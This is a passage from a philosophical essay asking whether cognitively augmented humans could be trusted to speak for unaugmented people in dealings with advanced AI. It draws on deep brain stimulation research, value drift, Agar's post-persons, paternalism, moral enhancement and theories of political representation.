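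Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, warns that the greatest danger of AI is that many people believe they understand it. It is easy to make the same mistake about augmented humans. An engineer who would not guess how an untested AI will behave may feel sure what a person whose intelligence had been enhanced would do, because he can imagine being that person.

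### Changing motives by accident

Treatment for Parkinson's disease can change what people want, even though doctors intend only to improve how they move. The usual drugs, levodopa and others that act on the brain's dopamine system, relieve tremor and stiffness. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, report that in some patients these drugs are also associated with gambling, hypersexuality and gorging on sweets.

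Deep brain stimulation (DBS) could have such effects because current meant for the circuits that control movement may spread to neighboring circuits that handle thinking and emotion. The current comes from a device like a pacemaker, which sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted deep in the brain. Case reports describe patients whose mood or self-control changed when the current spread this way, and doctors could usually correct the problem quickly by adjusting the device. An implant meant to improve Ana's planning would probably act directly on the thinking circuit, which also helps to regulate emotion.

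### What happens to patients with brain stimulators

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) provides the best evidence on whether a device in the brain changes the person. Implants that only record, like the speech implant used by the man with ALS, are a weaker test because they put no current into the brain.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality. A 2018 review by Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen found significant evidence of a link in only 12.5 per cent of first-hand studies, but this doesn't show what share of patients changed. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues agree in their 2018 reply, *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, that such changes seem relatively rare. Wilt and colleagues found very little evidence that DBS changes the traits of Parkinson's patients, but they found only one randomised trial, and most of the studies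 were too small to detect any but the strongest effects.

Some recent results look far more alarming. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 17 DBS patients and their close relatives compared the patients' personalities before and after treatment. Twelve patients (70.6 per cent) reported becoming less extraverted, and 14 relatives (82.4 per cent) reported more neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. But another 15 patients in the study received their medicine through a pump and had no electrodes in the brain. Ten of them reported becoming less conscientious, almost the same proportion as in the DBS group (66.7 against 64.7 per cent). The disease, the drugs or faulty memory might explain much of this. The DBS patients had also been treated for longer, a median of four years against six months for the pump group.

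*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* reports more encouraging results. Forty-nine patients chose the characteristics they most feared losing, and they and their care partners rated how strongly the patients showed them. The ratings went up after DBS. Both studies could be right, because patients may value their kindness or humour more than their score for extraversion.

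The size of the effect is hard to settle because researchers disagree about what counts as personality. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), discusses a definition so broad that it includes sensation and movement. Under that definition, a treatment that stops someone's hand from shaking changes their personality. The literature also contains much more argument than measurement. Of the 77 works in the 2025 review *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were reviews, commentaries or other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and only two reported original quantitative data.

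It is also hard to tell what causes a personality change after DBS. When the treatment succeeds, doctors often reduce a patient's drugs, which can increase apathy. Parkinson's disease itself can cause depression and gets worse over time. A patient who can move freely again may also return to work or argue more with his wife, and his family may see a new personality while he thinks he is living normally again. Pugh and colleagues argue that changes matter morally whether the current or the recovery caused them. The residents might agree, since Ana's indifference to the old and sick would harm them equally in either case. But they would still need to know the cause to decide whether adjusting her implant would help.

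Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that experimental psychiatric treatments may deliberately alter a patient's emotions and dispositions. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* suggests that a change that would be a side effect in a Parkinson's patient may be part of recovery in someone with OCD, who becomes freer to act on what she wants.

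The studies don't show whether a patient became more willing to let a stranger go without water, which is the kind of change the city most needs to know about. Wilt and colleagues divide personality into three layers: broad traits, such as extraversion; goals, values and moral attitudes; and the story people tell about their own lives. Most studies measured traits. Those on the middle layer mainly asked whether patients could take part in work, leisure and social life, and the answers tended to be encouraging. One also found that the importance patients gave to such goals rose in some cases and fell in others. In the few interview studies on the third layer, some patients felt more like themselves and others felt estranged.

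These patients were in a very different situation from Ana's. They were ill, and their doctors were trying to restore movement or relieve a disorder, not to raise healthy minds above the normal range. Ana might avoid the effects of disease and medication, but she might also receive a much more powerful intervention and keep it for decades. The evidence from DBS shows that a device can act on the brain for years without obviously changing most people's traits, though unwanted changes sometimes happen. It doesn't provide an estimate of how often cognitive enhancement would change someone's values.

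### Drift or moral progress?

Ana might also change her judgements for good reasons. A commenter in the reading group describes a dieter who refuses a biscuit, learns that he has three months to live, and eats it. He still cares about health and pleasure, but his situation has changed. Likewise, if Ana's implant helps her discover that the old pipes are about to burst, she may reverse her view on night-time cuts without caring less about the people affected.

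Harder cases arise when Ana reasons her way to new values, which could happen even if her implant worked properly. Danaher suggests that a benevolent person with superhuman intelligence might become an anti-natalist, someone who thinks it wrong to bring new people into existence, and conclude that human extinction would be best. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that could lead to less extreme but still drastic revisions. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped some human values in a way that gives people reason to distrust them. Selection might favour loyalty to one's own group, for example, whether or not such loyalty is right. If Ana found this convincing, she might stop favouring her own city over the neighbouring one.

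Ana would have rejected her new view before the implant, which suggests value drift, but she might have accepted it if she had understood the argument. Many people who came to oppose slavery had earlier accepted it, and few would call their change of mind drift. The ideal test would be to give the old Ana the new Ana's reasons and see whether she agreed, but nobody can run that test if understanding the reasons requires the implant.

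As a substitute, Ana could explain her new view to unaugmented people. If they accepted it after time to think, that would be some evidence of progress, though weaker if she had become very persuasive. If they could not follow her reasoning, they could not tell whether her new view was a moral discovery or a malfunction. Even if she were right that the neighbouring town deserves the water, she would no longer be doing the job the city gave her, and she ought to tell the council before the next round of talks.

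### Does the city need the same Ana?

A more radical objection is that Ana might not survive the enhancement, and so could not keep the city's trust. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that radical enhancement might end the person who chose it. Many enthusiasts believe that a person is essentially a pattern of information, which could continue in different hardware. Schneider objects that if a machine copied Ana's pattern while leaving her alive, two people would have the same pattern, and they could not both be the original Ana. Enhancement raises a further problem because its purpose is to change the pattern. A better memory seems harmless, but a person who believes she is her pattern has to say how much of it can change before she is gone, and Schneider thinks nobody has a good account of where to draw the line.

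If a person's survival depends on her living brain instead, replacing enough of it with chips might also end her existence. Schneider doesn't claim to know which theory is correct. She concludes that people should be cautious, because someone who expects to become superintelligent may be replaced by a different being.

*Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, explores the related intuition that an enhanced person "is not the same person any more". It focuses on enhancements that take less effort or time than ordinary self-improvement. Speed could matter because a woman who studies water engineering for ten years has time to fit what she learns into the rest of her life. An implant that gave her the same knowledge overnight would not give her that time.

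For Ana, the question of identity may be a matter of life and death, but the city might care more about whether her commitments survive. A politician who takes a bribe can break his promises while remaining the same person, and a new mayor can honour an agreement that the old mayor signed. If the person who wakes after the operation has Ana's knowledge of the city, shares her concern for the residents and accepts her instructions, she could do the work even if Schneider would call her someone new.

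Identity still matters to the city in two ways. First, the residents chose Ana for how she had behaved over many years, and that record is evidence about the augmented woman only if the dispositions behind it survived. Second, Ana made a promise. If she no longer exists, her successor would have to make the promise again, and the residents would need a chance to decide whether to accept her. They could ask for both after every major upgrade, even if philosophers still disagree about whether Ana survived it.

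### Ten upgrades

Even if each upgrade changes little, several can add up to a large change. Suppose Ana judges 1,000 imaginary rationing cases and then receives ten upgrades, one a year. Each leaves 95 per cent of her judgements unchanged, and the changes are independent, so earlier changes do not affect which judgements change next. After the first upgrade, 950 of the originals remain untouched. After the second, about 902 remain, and after the tenth,

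$$1000 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 599.$$

Suppose Ana is augmented once a year for ten years, and each time 19 out of 20 of her judgements stay the same. About 60 per cent of her original judgements survive all ten augmentations. Ana could endorse every step, because each year she compares her judgements with the previous year's and thinks the changed ones have improved, but the original Ana never gets to approve the final result.

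The answer depends heavily on independence. If every upgrade disturbed the same 50 difficult cases, 950 judgements would survive. If each disturbed 50 new ones, only 500 would. Some judgements might also change back. If each case has a yes-or-no answer and every upgrade has a 5 per cent chance of reversing it, the expected number that match the original at the end is

$$1000 \times \frac{1 + 0.9^{10}}{2} \approx 674.$$

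These numbers also give every judgement equal weight. Four hundred changed judgements about whether odd or even house numbers should get water first might not matter, while a single one about cutting off dialysis patients could be a disaster. The third premise requires that Ana not end up with values that unaugmented people would find alien. Her opinions can still change, since human values already vary widely and ordinary people change their minds over ten years.

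### What safeguards could detect

Making upgrades small and testing Ana after each one would help her doctors catch a sudden change and identify its cause. They would miss gradual drift if they compared her only with the previous version, so they should also compare her with the original record. A short test might not reveal the effect of one small upgrade. Suppose an upgrade altered about five answers in 100 cases, and Ana usually changed about five on a retest anyway because some cases were close. The doctors could easily mistake the upgrade's effect for this normal variation. After ten upgrades, about 40 answers would differ from the original record, which would be much easier to notice.

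Reversible augmentations allow another test. Pugh and colleagues point out that researchers can compare a DBS patient with the device on and off. If Ana's old judgements returned when her implant was off, the implant was probably maintaining the change. If they did not return, the implant might still have caused the change, because she could remember an argument she first understood with its help. She might also reject her augmented reasoning simply because she could no longer follow it. The test might not be possible if an enhancement permanently altered her genes or added brain tissue.

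Being able to turn a device off also helps only if someone decides to do it. Pugh and colleagues note that many drugs wear off between doses, so patients regularly see what life is like without them. A DBS patient, by contrast, may decide whether to continue while the current is still influencing her. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, which concerns devices that adjust to brain activity, reports that 30 per cent of the researchers interviewed raised unwanted effects on personality and identity. These included mania in patients with OCD, and some patients do not recognise that their mental state is harming them. Before her first operation, Ana could therefore agree to regular periods with the implant off, on a schedule she could not change once augmented.

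A comparison group of unaugmented people would show how much people change anyway. If colleagues who had spent ten years on water policy kept 850 of their 1,000 original judgements while Ana kept 600, age and the job alone probably wouldn't explain the difference. The group would also show whether her new views were still within the range of ordinary disagreement.

The city could not easily show whether the implant had distorted Ana's motives or helped her see more clearly. Pugh and colleagues describe the same difficulty with deep brain stimulation (DBS). When a patient's symptoms improve and her personality changes, the stimulation itself or the improvement could have caused the change. To separate the two, researchers would need a second group whose symptoms improved equally without DBS, and such patients are hard to find. In Ana's case, the city would need people who had become as capable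 as she is without an implant, and if it had such people, it could have sent one of them instead.

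## Would augmented people side with the unaugmented?

The fourth premise is that Ana will side with the residents when her interests conflict with theirs. She could fail to do so even if she kept every value she had before her operation, because most people put themselves and those close to them first. Suppose the city's AI proposes night-time power cuts but exempts some essential equipment, including neural implants, and the exemption lengthens every household's power cut by ten minutes. Ana can honestly defend the exemption, since she couldn't oversee the AI in an emergency if her implant had shut down. But she also benefits from it, and few residents could tell which reason motivated her.

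### Reasons to expect loyalty

Ana remembers life without an implant, including getting lost in a contract and having to trust an expert's summary. That should help her guess what the residents will misunderstand and want to ask. It may not make her sympathetic, since people who have escaped a hardship can be impatient with those still in it. After a few years, she may feel that anyone who turned down an implant has chosen to be confused.

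Ana's family and friends give her a more direct stake in the outcome. If the old districts lose their water, her mother loses hers too. But someone who knows 500 people in a city of a million knows only one resident in 2,000, and affection for those 500 could lead her to protect their streets at the expense of others. Her family and friends may also be the next to get implants, because she can advise them and perhaps pay. She may find it hard to stay close to them, too. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar warns that much of what people value, including the distinctively human ways they relate to those closest to them, assumes human-level capacities. If Ana can tell how her brother's story will end from its first few words, she may call him less often, even if she loves him as much as before.

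Ana and the residents also share an interest in keeping AI from displacing them. An AI that could manage without a million residents could probably soon manage without her, especially if MIRI is right that no implant will keep people level with it. This gives her a reason to be loyal to the residents even if she feels no affection for them. However, the AI or its owners could offer her a separate deal, such as guaranteed power for her implant in return for her support. A far-sighted negotiator would refuse, doubting that anyone would enforce the deal once the residents had lost their influence, but a frightened one might accept. Her job also creates a conflict of interest. The city needs her only while it can't deal with the AI on its own, so she may be reluctant to help it do without her.

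### Augmented from birth

The first intermediaries would almost certainly be people who received their implants as adults. The reasons to trust intermediaries are therefore strongest at first, and some weaken with the next generation.

The first thing to disappear would be the memory of life without augmentation. A woman augmented from birth would know about ordinary confusion only from descriptions. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) points out that different experiences would shape the values of radically enhanced people, so they might judge the results of enhancement quite differently from people today. If a city's laws became too complicated for most residents to read, a man who grew up without an implant might count that as a loss, while a woman who had always found such laws easy might not notice the change.

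Family ties would last a little longer, because the first children augmented from birth would still have unaugmented parents and perhaps unaugmented older siblings, though their own children might have neither. Friendships with unaugmented children could end sooner, if augmented children found ordinary lessons so slow that their parents sent them to separate schools. Blackford notes that in 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted a "splitting of the human", with one part of humanity perfecting its existing nature and the other altering itself. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, describes how an enhanced elite and a vast ordinary underclass might emerge in a decent liberal democracy, without a tyrant, through social distrust, cognitive biases and people's resistance to knowledge.

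The shared interest in resisting displacement depends on whether the AI threatens an augmented person too, not on when she received her implant. It may therefore be the only one of the three that the city could count on in fifty years.

### Bostrom on living with posthumans

The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted that posthumans would see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first to avoid being enslaved or killed.

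Nick Bostrom answered them in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He argued that every society contains groups that could overpower the rest if they joined forces. The tallest 90 per cent of the population could kill or enslave the shortest 10 per cent, for instance, but they don't. Laws and institutions restrain such groups, even though citizens already differ widely in strength and intelligence. Bostrom also thought enhancement was more likely to vary in kind and degree, with enhanced and unenhanced people overlapping in ability, than to divide people into two separate camps. He saw human and posthuman dignity as compatible.

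The comparison with height is a good answer to predictions of genocide, but it is less useful for predicting who would hold power. Being tall doesn't put anyone in charge of the courts, and short people can understand whatever tall people are planning. An augmented minority, by contrast, might draft the laws, advise the police and conduct every negotiation with the AI. Bostrom's overlapping range of abilities would help, because someone slightly less augmented than Ana could follow most of her work and explain it to someone slightly less augmented still. But if abilities were spread that evenly, the city would have less need for a special class of intermediaries.

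### Agar's argument

Laws protect people from wrongdoing. Agar raises the stranger possibility that augmented people could sacrifice everyone else without doing anything wrong. His argument, in Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013), has four steps:

1. Moral status may come in levels above that of a person.
2. Enhancement could create beings at such a level.
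3. Those beings could have a moral justification for sacrificing ordinary persons to gain great benefits for themselves.
4. Nobody has a duty to create them, so it is wrong to run the risk.

Moral status is how much a being counts in its own right compared with others. It determines what others owe the being and may do to it, and is separate from how well the being behaves. Agar distinguishes three levels that many philosophers accept. A rock has no claim on anyone, a sheep or a cat has some, and a person has more. It would be a mistake to save a rock from a burning building and leave a cat, or to save the cat and leave a person. Agar argues that because people have found three levels within the range of minds they know, they should expect at least one more in the unlimited range above. He compares this with the search for intelligent life elsewhere, which extrapolates from one inhabited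 planet, and calls his own evidence somewhat better because it has three cases.

Enhancement could raise people to the higher moral status because, on the accounts Agar discusses, personhood rests on a cognitive capacity such as practical reasoning, the ability to work out what one ought to do. This capacity has no upper limit, unlike knowledge of English, which could in principle be perfect because the language contains only what its speakers collectively know. Agar thinks that improving practical reasoning far enough beyond the human range would give someone a new moral status, and he calls such beings post-persons.

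To show what their higher status would involve, he borrows the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that protection against being sacrificed comes in degrees. It may be right, for example, to send a few workers to their deaths in a failing nuclear reactor to save a town. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it is permissible to sacrifice an ordinary person only if this saves at least 1,000 others, and a post-person only if it saves at least 10,000. In a disaster that threatened 5,000 people, the city could then sacrifice Ana's neighbour to save them, but not Ana.

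Disasters like that are rare. Agar worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit instead of preventing a great harm. Doctors may not kill one person in an experiment to develop a cure for others, however valuable the cure. Agar considers two explanations for this rule. Persons might be protected because they can reason, which would stay true however many post-persons there were. Or they might be protected because they have the highest status of anyone involved, which would stop being true once the first post-person existed. He favours the second explanation, because humans already feed carrots to rabbits and run lethal experiments on monkeys to treat human diseases. Post-persons might run similar experiments on humans, who would resemble them closely enough to be useful subjects.

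Agar doesn't expect ordinary persons to get much in return for being harmed. Monkeys help researchers develop treatments for Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would give a monkey priority over a human patient for those treatments. He admits that neither post-persons nor these harms are certain. But he argues, as people do about climate change, that even a moderate probability of something so bad is reason enough to avoid it.

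### Is there a level above personhood?

Allen Buchanan, whose work Agar sets out to answer, doubts that there is a moral status higher than a person's. For Buchanan, a person is someone who can reason about what to do and who can hold others to account and answer to them in turn. In his view, everyone with this capacity has the same status, however well they use it. A judge may reason better than the defendant, but killing either would be equally wrong. An implant that greatly improved Ana's reasoning would therefore make her more able without raising her status.

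Agar replies that a threshold can have another one above it. A language school may put students who know a little Spanish in the same intermediate class as students who know much more, and still offer an advanced class. Likewise, moderate differences in reasoning might not affect status, while a very large one might raise it. Human equality fits both accounts equally well, since nobody has yet met anyone far beyond the human range.

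Buchanan also asks why nobody can describe a higher level if there is one. He concedes that this could be a failure of imagination, and he keeps to the same cautious position in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2012), a reply to another critic. Agar thinks we should expect this difficulty, because anyone who truly understood the reasoning that makes a being a post-person could do that reasoning, at least haltingly, and would already be one. But as Agar accepts, this means that ordinary people would be equally baffled whether or not post-persons were possible. His case then depends on extrapolating from the three known levels. Those levels seem to differ in kind, since a rock feels nothing and a sheep cannot hold anyone to account. They give little reason to think that having more of a capacity persons already possess would produce a fourth level.

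*Superhuman Moral Standing*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, distinguishes several ways a being might count for more morally than humans do. One is to have vastly more of something that already matters, such as happiness, rationality or the ability to flourish. Schwitzgebel notes that people don't normally give extra moral weight to someone who feels joy and misery more intensely than her even-tempered neighbour, or to someone who reasons better. If everyone above some threshold counts equally, superhumans might count no more than humans do. To count for more, they might need so much more of the capacity that it became a difference in kind.

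Another route is a capacity that humans lack and can't imagine, just as a sea turtle can't imagine cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel can describe such a capacity only in the abstract, but he isn't sure it is impossible. People who think moral standing comes from a single thing, such as pleasure, can dismiss this possibility, but those who think it comes from several things have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all.

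His remaining route concerns how people are counted. Equality requires the city to give each person the same weight, but some future AI persons might split into a hundred copies and later merge, wholly or in part. An emulated Ana could raise the same problem. If the city rations electricity per person, she might claim one share or a hundred, and she could increase her allowance by copying herself beforehand. Ordinary residents could then lose out even if each copy had only the same status as they did.

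### Would post-persons be right, and would they do it?

Ordinary people can't assess a status they can't describe, so Agar wants them to defer to sincere beings who reason better, as a student defers to a mathematician. Agar himself, for instance, still finds it absurd that 0.99 recurring equals 1, but he believes it. The bioethicist David Wasserman objected that expert reasoning doesn't eventually settle moral questions as it does mathematical ones. Agar relies on the philosopher Michael Smith, who understands moral truth as what people would agree on if they were ideally rational and informed. But Wasserman pointed out that Smith's evidence is the gradual consensus on matters such as slavery, women's rights and democracy. One can accept that consensus as progress without deferring to whoever is cleverest on the next question. The consensus is also an awkward precedent for Agar, because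 in each of those cases people came to reject a ranking that others had considered obvious.

Wasserman also doubted that enhanced beings would reach Agar's conclusion in good faith. They would be judging their own importance, and most courts don't allow judges to hear cases in which they have a stake.

Michael Hauskeller, another philosopher who replied to Agar, thinks that talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity. Saying that a rock has no moral status sums up the fact that it can't feel or think, so nothing anyone does can hurt it. This undercuts the idea that the residents have rights because they are at the top. If Ana's abilities rose tenfold, a resident without water would be just as thirsty as before and have just as many plans for the next day. Hauskeller also argued that creating beings of higher status would not be wrong even if it were possible.

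Thomas Douglas agrees with Agar that post-persons may be possible and disputes only his conclusion. Agar assumes that post-persons would always treat ordinary persons as morality requires, but he estimates the effects from how humans treat monkeys, which is often badly. *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (Douglas, 2012) argues that the right comparison is a world in which humans treat animals only in justified ways, and that animals in that world might be no worse off for having humans around. Even uncompensated harm might not settle the matter. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that has only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but it is far from clear that creating persons would be wrong, since many of them would have rich and fulfilling lives. This argument may not reassure the ordinary persons who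 would be harmed.

Parker Crutchfield distinguishes what post-persons would be allowed to do from what they would actually do. In *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, he considers post-persons whose superiority is moral, and expects them to resemble the best people alive today, who put others' interests ahead of their own. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, is Leopold Socha, a former thief who worked as a sewer inspector in Nazi-occupied Lvov. Socha hid Jewish families in the sewers, at first for payment, but he soon treated saving them as his mission and risked his life to bring them food and medicine. His story gives some hope that a paid intermediary might become a devoted one, but it is no assurance about Ana, because her implant makes her more intelligent and Socha's courage didn't come from intelligence.

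What augmented people believe about moral status matters more to the city than which philosopher is right. A few hundred intermediaries who had convinced themselves that they counted for more than unaugmented people could act on that belief even if Buchanan had refuted it. Agar would allow what Blackford quotes him as calling moderate enhancement, which keeps abilities within or close to what is currently possible for human beings. That may be too little for Ana to keep up with advanced AI, and each further enhancement would bring her closer to the beings Agar doesn't want anyone to create.

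### Overruled for their own good

A separate worry, raised by the philosopher and bioethicist Daniel Wikler, is that augmented people might take decisions away from the unaugmented out of kindness, even if everyone agreed that Ana and the residents were moral equals. Robin Hanson's *Future Incompetence* (2009) quotes the main passages of Wikler's argument, which starts with people who have mild intellectual disabilities and manage well on certain farms but not in a city. Their abilities are the same in both places, but the majority has arranged city life to suit itself, and people who can't cope with the arrangements become incompetent by moving there. A humane society then limits some of their choices to protect them from serious or irreversible harm.

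Enhanced people might arrange society to suit themselves, and ordinary adults might then find it as hard to manage as those farm workers found the city. Wikler concludes that the enhanced would be within their rights to restrict the freedom of "normals" for humanitarian reasons. Buchanan's threshold wouldn't prevent this, because competence, unlike personhood, depends on a person's surroundings. An ordinary adult could therefore lose the right to decide for herself without having changed at all.

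Suppose the residents vote to keep full water pressure all summer. Ana calculates that the reservoir will be empty by September and that everyone will then have to queue at standpipes for six weeks. She explains this, but the residents vote again with the same result. She is sure they have misjudged their own interests, and on Wikler's reasoning she might compare herself to a guardian who stops a confused man from signing away his house.

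The comparison depends on why people voted as they did. Some may not have followed the calculation. Others may have followed it but distrusted Ana, perhaps because of the exemption for implants. Market gardeners with crops in the ground may have understood everything and preferred six weeks of queuing to losing a year's income. Ana's implant makes her better at predicting when the reservoir will run dry, but not at judging how much the gardeners would mind the queues. Only the first group bears any resemblance to people a court would call incompetent, and democracies let people vote on things they misunderstand.

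*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends a classical liberal answer to Wikler. On this view, competent people may restrict the freedom of the incompetent for their own good, but enhanced people may not do the same to people of normal ability. This answer works well if competence is a fixed standard that ordinary adults meet, but Wikler's farm example suggests that it isn't fixed, because the ability that was enough for one way of life was not enough for another.

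The farm also suggests changing the city instead. The council could insist on a rota that any resident can follow, even if a more complicated scheme would save another 5 per cent of the water. Ana might think this wasteful, but residents who can follow the rules can also object to them, and nobody then has to decide whether they are competent.

Hanson asks anyone who thinks a superior mind justifies ruling other people's lives whether they would accept the same treatment from future people with greatly enhanced minds. Ana could ask herself whether she would let a newer intermediary with a better implant overrule her for her own good. If not, she should hesitate to overrule the residents. If she honestly would, she would be consistent, but the residents would still have lost their vote.

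She could also steer the residents' decision less openly than by overruling a vote. As their interpreter, she could describe the standpipes in vivid detail and leave out the option the gardeners wanted, so that the residents would pick the one she preferred. If she did this for their benefit, she might not think of it as disloyal.

### Making the intermediary more moral

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think it is dangerous to raise people's intelligence without also improving their morals. Their paper *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) starts from the claim that it is easier to harm than to help. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Living things and complex systems also depend on many conditions at once, so removing one can destroy them. If a city's water has to pass through twenty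 pumping stations in a row, one person could cut it off by disabling any of them, but could keep it flowing only by protecting all twenty.

As technology improves, more people can do harm on a vast scale, and in a large enough population a few of them will want to. The same reasoning applies to a class of intermediaries with privileged access to advanced AI. Suppose one augmented person in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe if she could, and that each case is independent. Among $n$ such people, the chance that at least one is dangerous is

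$$1 - 0.999^{\,n},$$

which is about 1 per cent for ten people and about 86 per cent for 2,000. Cognitive enhancement makes this worse in one respect, according to Persson and Savulescu, because it speeds up the science that produces the weapons. They don't want to stop it, since the same science might be needed to find ways of improving people's morals. They want both kinds of enhancement, and they would aim the moral kind at altruism and the sense of justice.

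Under this proposal, Ana would receive a moral enhancement along with her cognitive one. Douglas's *Moral Enhancement* (2008) explains why this might appeal even to people who dislike other enhancements. Someone who gives herself better motives seems much less likely to harm unenhanced people than someone who makes herself more intelligent, who may take their jobs or look down on them. Evidence that any existing drug could improve someone's motives is still preliminary, so the proposal is largely hypothetical.

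Better motives also might not solve the city's problem. A stronger sense of justice might make Ana give up the exemption for implants, but greater altruism could make her more eager to protect the residents from their own vote. John Harris, a long-standing critic of Persson and Savulescu, worried that biological measures against prejudice might also weaken kinship ties, and Ana's ties to her family are one of the reasons to trust her. *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (Rakić and Ćirković, 2016) includes respect for people's autonomy and liberty among its goals for moral enhancement, which would at least address the paternalism.

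Harris thinks cognitive enhancement is enough by itself, because people who reason better will also see more clearly what is right. Rakić and Ćirković answer that someone might come to understand that racial prejudice is wrong without gaining any motivation to act on that understanding. Someone could also be motivated to act morally but be mistaken about what is right. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, reports that Persson and Savulescu later distinguished an enhancement that ensures moral improvement from one that only makes people more motivated to be moral. A strongly motivated augmented person with a mistaken view of fairness might be harder to stop than a less motivated one.

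In his best-known objection, Harris fears that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to choose good by making wrongdoing impossible. Persson and Savulescu reply that an enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the most moral people today, who are not made less free by finding cruelty unthinkable. This reply is harder to apply to the "God machine", their imaginary device that removes a person's wish to do something immoral as soon as she forms it. *Better living through chemistry* argues that such a machine could make people unfree even if it intervened only when they chose to act immorally. It draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that freedom requires the absence of domination, so a person who lives under another's unchecked power is unfree even if the other never interferes. By that standard, even if Ana were perfectly kind, the residents would be unfree if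 they had no defence against a change in her mood.

Whoever programs a moral enhancement must also decide what counts as moral. Rakić and Ćirković raise this problem about the God machine, and argue that putting an elected government in control would not solve it, because the government would still be prescribing what people may want. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that a society-wide programme would commit the state to one controversial view of how people ought to live. Enhancing only the intermediaries would interfere with fewer minds, but Sparrow also argues that people who were reliably more moral than others would seem to have a claim to a larger share of political power. The city would be giving that claim to the few people who already spoke to the AI on its behalf.

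The choice of which morality to strengthen in Ana could decide the negotiations before they began. Residents of the dry hill districts think a fair scheme gives the most water to those with the greatest need, while families along the river think it should respect the rights they have held for generations. Both are ordinary human views of justice, and an engineer told to strengthen Ana's sense of justice would have to know which one to strengthen.

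## Authority to speak for others, and ways to check it

Even if the engineer strengthened the right sense of justice in Ana, the residents would still not have appointed her, and they might never find out if she made a mistake or took a bribe. The fifth premise is that unaugmented people can authorise and check an intermediary whose work they could not do themselves.

### What makes Ana a representative

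In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several things people mean by "representative", and theorists still start from her distinctions. Two of them are authorisation, which is how a representative got her position, and accountability, which is what the people she represents can do to her if she acts against their wishes. If a city council votes to send Ana to talks and can dismiss her afterwards, she is both authorised and accountable. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* points out, neither provides a standard for how well she does the work. If Ana did it badly, she would still be the city's representative until the council dismissed her.

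A person can also represent others by being like them. Pitkin thought people should choose representatives for what they do, not what they look like. That view favors Ana, because the way she differs from the residents is what qualifies her for the job. Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist, argues that likeness matters in some circumstances, such as when a disadvantaged group distrusts outsiders who might speak for it, or when its interests are so new that nobody has fully put them into words. Residents who face an advanced AI for the first time may well be in both situations.

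Some theorists argue that representatives should resemble the people they speak for, because only members of a group can understand it. The philosopher Wendy Salkin points out that a strong version of this argument also counts against representatives from within the group. If nobody could grasp what residents need without living as they do, even a typical resident could not explain those needs to outsiders, including the city's AI. Salkin also describes situations in which an unlike representative may be acceptable, such as a forum that shuts out the group's own members. Talks too fast for an ordinary person to follow are arguably such a forum. But the AI's owners could slow the talks down, so if residents are shut out, it is because the owners refused to do so.

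Pitkin gave most weight to acting in other people's interests while responding to their wishes. She thought of the represented as people with their own judgement, who would normally not object to what their representative did in their name. If they did object, the representative would owe them a good explanation. This standard works well when people can see what their representative is doing. If Ana trades away the city's right to inspect its own pumps in clause 3,112, the residents may not object because they don't know it happened, so the council could infer very little from their silence.

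### Instructions or judgement

A delegate does what the people who sent her want, while a trustee does what she thinks is best for them. Suppose the council tells Ana that no district may go without water two nights running. The AI offers full water pressure all summer if it can run the sewage works for the next ten years. Nobody gave Ana instructions about sewage, so as a delegate she has to go back and ask the council, but as a trustee she can accept.

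Edmund Burke made the best-known case for trustees when he told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment". According to Pitkin, Burke saw interests as objective and independent of what any particular person wanted. If a city's interests are objective facts, like the depth of its reservoir, the best-informed person should be able to find them, and an implant strengthens the case for letting her decide. But the market gardeners would rather queue for six weeks than lose a year's income, and Ana has to ask them to learn of that interest because she cannot work it out from the depth of the reservoir.

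Andrew Rehfeld, another political theorist, thinks the contrast between delegates and trustees combines three separate matters: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement she relies on, and how much the prospect of punishment or reward affects her. The city can therefore decide each one separately. Ana could aim at the good of the whole city and not just her district, use her own judgement about pipes and contracts, follow the council's judgement about who should go short, and remain subject to dismissal at any time.

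This seems much better than a pure version of either role, but Ana would have to decide which questions are technical. A new pumping schedule can look technical even if it leaves the top floors of the hill districts without water at breakfast. She could therefore keep a lot of power by calling things technical. The council could reduce this by ruling in advance that any change in who gets or controls water must come back for a vote, even if Ana considers it technical.

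### Speaking for people who never asked

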